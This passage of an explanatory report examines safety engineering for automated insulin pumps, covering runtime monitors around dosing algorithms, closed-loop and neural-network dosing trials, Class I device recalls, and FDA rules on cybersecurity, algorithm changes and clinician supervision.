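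Timing problems can cause a similar failure. PlainRecalls describes a timing and processor communication problem in one software version of Medtronic's MiniMed 780G that could trigger an error and suspend insulin delivery. The recall covered 577 pumps.

### Safety layers around the dosing algorithm

Automated insulin delivery systems usually have several protections around the dosing algorithm. For example, the MiniMed 780G can suspend insulin when glucose is low or when the software predicts that it soon will be. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that combined closed-loop dosing with a suspend feature in the pump.

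The algorithm can also respond less strongly when its forecast is uncertain. A correction bolus is reasonable if a forecast of 180 mg/dL could be wrong by 10 mg/dL, but the same bolus might cause low blood glucose if the forecast could be wrong by 80. *Evaluation of an Artificial Pancreas with Enhanced Model Predictive Control* (Pinsker, Laguna Sanz and colleagues, 2018) tested a "trust index" that adjusts insulin delivery to the confidence interval around the predicted glucose. Participants were asked to exercise without telling the system, because exercise can lower glucose unexpectedly.

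Another approach starts with the harm to be avoided. For a pump, the hazard analysis that traces accidents to commands issued in the wrong circumstances gives rules like these:

| Command | Dangerous when | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give a correction bolus | Glucose is low or falling, or much insulin is already active | Low glucose |
| Suspend insulin | Glucose is high and rising, and little insulin is active | Ketoacidosis |
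| Keep the present rate | Glucose is outside the safe range and moving further away | Either |

An engineer can turn each rule into signal temporal logic. For the wearer in the model, one might be

G( (glucose < 100 and active insulin > 3) → bolus = 0 )

A monitor can check this before the pump carries out a command. Like other forms of runtime assurance, it also works when a neural network chooses the dose. Developers can adjust the thresholds for each wearer by testing them on simulated patients, such as those in the UVA/Padova simulator.

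The monitor can safely block a bolus if the wearer's glucose is not dangerously high, because a short delay does little harm. It can't safely add insulin every time it detects possible high glucose, because the reading might be false. Alerting the wearer to check their glucose and the tubing is usually safer.

The monitor also depends on accurate information. If a pod leaks 4 units of insulin, the software may still count all 4 as active, and the monitor could then block a bolus that the wearer needs. Overestimating active insulin protects against low glucose but hides an insulin shortage.

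### The 2019 trial of closed-loop control

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to one of two groups. For 26 weeks, 112 used Control-IQ, a Tandem system that adjusts background insulin, gives automatic correction boluses and has a separate safety module against low glucose. The other 56 used a glucose sensor and a pump that did not adjust insulin automatically.

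The closed-loop group spent 71% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, up from 61%, while the control group stayed at 59%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Control-IQ reduced high glucose without increasing time below 70 mg/dL, which was 1.58% with the system and 2.25% without it, an adjusted difference of 13 minutes a day.

Time in range is calculated from the readings of the same kind of sensor that guides the doses, so a sensor error could affect both. Brown and colleagues also had a laboratory measure glycated hemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It was 0.33 percentage points lower in the closed-loop group, so the improvement also appeared in a measurement that did not rely on the sensor.

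The trial gives weaker evidence about rare emergencies. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia, meaning an episode in which altered consciousness left them needing help. But 112 people followed for half a year is only 56 person-years, so by the 3/n rule the rate could still be as high as about 5 episodes per 100 people a year. In the year before the trial, 6 of the 112 had had such an episode. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis during the trial.

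A software error during the trial also tested the fallback. In some cases the error stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours or caused an unwanted bolus when delivery restarted. Nobody suffered serious harm. The researchers switched off closed-loop control in March 2019, and 33 participants ran their pumps without it until they could install an update at home. The median wait was 14 days, and the longest was four weeks. The results include this period, so they reflect some of the effect of a real failure. People in the closed-loop group also made 28 unscheduled visits for problems with trial devices.

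### Later trials and neural-network dosing

A smaller trial gave similar results with a different algorithm. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports that 36 adults with type 1 diabetes used each treatment for 12 days. Automation raised the median time in range from 61% to 69% and cut time below 70 mg/dL from 3.5% to 1.6%. The system was operating 90.2% of the time, and the median in Brown and colleagues' trial was 90%. At that rate, automation is off for 2.4 hours a day, and insulin delivery has to be safe without it.

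Events that occur while a closed loop is not running can matter more than the algorithm. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* describes a trial in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Their glucose was between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time with closed-loop control and 37.7% with standard therapy. One participant had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period, but while the closed loop was not running.

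None of these three reports presents its algorithm as a neural network. Many dosing algorithms use model predictive control, which simulates the effect of possible doses over the next few hours and picks the best. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of such an algorithm. Their trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), compares the network with the original. The registry entry, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists 15 participants who used each algorithm for 18 hours, in random order. This suits a first check of feasibility, but a total of about 11 days of use per algorithm is far too little to estimate the rate of rare dosing errors.

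The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later pilot by Pryor and colleagues of the AIDANET system. Its network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, which makes it easier to fit on a pump. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used AIDANET for one week and their usual commercial system for another. Without meal announcements, they spent 67.7% of the time in range and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL. Time in range was 70.5% with a simplified meal bolus, so even a rough announcement may help, although with six people the difference could easily be chance.

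In a check on past data, 99% of AIDANET's small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. An error of that size would change glucose by 1.6 mg/dL in a wearer whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. If the pump doses every five minutes, about three of its 288 daily doses could differ by more. Twelve errors of 0.0317 units in the same direction would add up to 0.38 units in an hour, or 19 mg/dL for the same wearer. The two algorithms did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin would be most dangerous.

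If engineers train a neural network to copy a known dosing algorithm, they can compare each of the network's doses with the algorithm's. They would have no such reference for a network that learned its own dosing policy. However, the comparison covers only the situations in the data, and the network repeats any mistakes in the original algorithm.

### What went wrong in service

Trials are too short to reveal many manufacturing faults, so much of the evidence on failures comes from recalls. The FDA calls a recall Class I if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The 2025–2026 Libre recall, both Omnipod recalls and the Mobi recall are Class I.

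Two other recalls show how faults can arise from interactions between parts. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* concerns Tandem pumps whose software could give an unexpected correction bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. According to *FDA recall Z-1751-2026*, gravity could cause MiniMed pumps to deliver too much insulin when held above the point where the tube enters the body, and too little when held below it. The dosing algorithm does not directly measure the pump's height, so it can react only after glucose has changed.

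In the table, a dash means that the recall record gives no count.

| Product | Fault | Effect on insulin | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors (2024) | Readings too high | Too much | 2 |
| Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors (2025–2026) | Readings too low | Too little | 860 serious, 7 deaths |
| Omnipod 5 (March 2026) | Torn tube inside the pod | Too little | 476 serious |
| Omnipod (May 2026) | Torn tube above the skin | Too little | 24 serious |
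| Tandem pumps with G7 sensor | Software error | Unexpected bolus | – |
| Tandem Mobi | False motor fault | Delivery stops | – |
| MiniMed 780G (2026) | Timing and processor fault | Delivery stops | – |
| MiniMed pumps (2026) | Pump height changes pressure | Too much or too little | – |

These counts are not injury rates, and a report of an injury does not prove that the device caused it. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million Libre sensors were affected and that about 60 of the more than 700 injuries reported by then were in the United States. Particle.news' *FDA Issues Early Alert on Certain FreeStyle Libre 3 Sensors* adds that the 3 million sensors were distributed in the United States, so dividing the worldwide injuries by 3 million would overstate the risk. The US figures give about one reported injury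 per 50,000 sensors, but many sensors had not yet been used, and users may not report every injury.

Most of the reported injuries involve too little insulin. This may reflect which parts were defective, but it shows that a designer who guards only against low glucose misses a serious hazard. None of the causes in the table is a learned component. A better dosing network would not have repaired a torn tube, although better monitoring might have detected the tear sooner.

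### Rules for security and algorithm changes

The FDA reviews cybersecurity as part of a device's safety. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on February 3, 2026, covers the device as well as hospital networks, connected devices and update servers. For an insulin pump, that would include the phone app and the sensor's radio link.

Most of the guidance is advice, but it also explains duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Makers of internet-capable "cyber devices" must plan how to deal with vulnerabilities, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* notes that failing to comply is a prohibited act under the law.

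A component list lets a manufacturer quickly find its affected pumps when somebody discovers a flaw in shared software, but it doesn't repair them. Bagchi and colleagues point out that many cyber-physical systems contain old parts that nobody can upgrade. If a security update fails to install, the pump must still be able to deliver insulin.

Another problem is that developers may want to retrain learned algorithms often, and each change could require a new submission to the FDA. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further submissions. *FDA Issues Guidance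 on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a glucose forecast on new data if the forecast's errors do not increase and simulated patients spend no more time below 70 mg/dL. The tests should cover the whole pump, because a more accurate forecast could worsen the doses set by a rule that engineers had tuned to the old one, much as new predictions led to Waymo's school-bus defect.

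### When a clinician is present

In closed-loop anaesthesia, software adjusts the flow of an anaesthetic drug based on measurements such as the patient's brain activity. Like insulin, the drug can't be withdrawn once it is in the blood. But an anaesthetist is in the room and can stop the infusion, support the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and wait for the drug to wear off. If the brain sensor fails, the anaesthetist can set the dose by hand using other signs. Someone wearing an insulin pump, by contrast, may be asleep and alone, with their judgement impaired by low glucose.

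A surgical robot can often stop without causing immediate harm, and the surgeon can then withdraw the instruments and continue by hand. Stopping is not enough if a vessel is bleeding or the robot is holding tissue under tension. Surgeons also have to stay practised enough to take over, especially as robots progress from steadying a surgeon's hand to carrying out whole tasks.

Remote surgery weakens this fallback because the surgeon depends on a network connection, so someone beside the patient must be able to take over if it fails. The FDA is turning its attention to both autonomous and remote systems (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). It scheduled a public workshop on their benefits and risks for December 2–3, 2026 (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026). Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity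 requirements in its draft guidance and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

The FDA also considered supervision in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the proposed framework rates risk by how independently a device acts and how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. The framework treats a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. The FDA paper is not guidance and does not set rules for insulin pumps, but an overnight pump would rank high on both measures.
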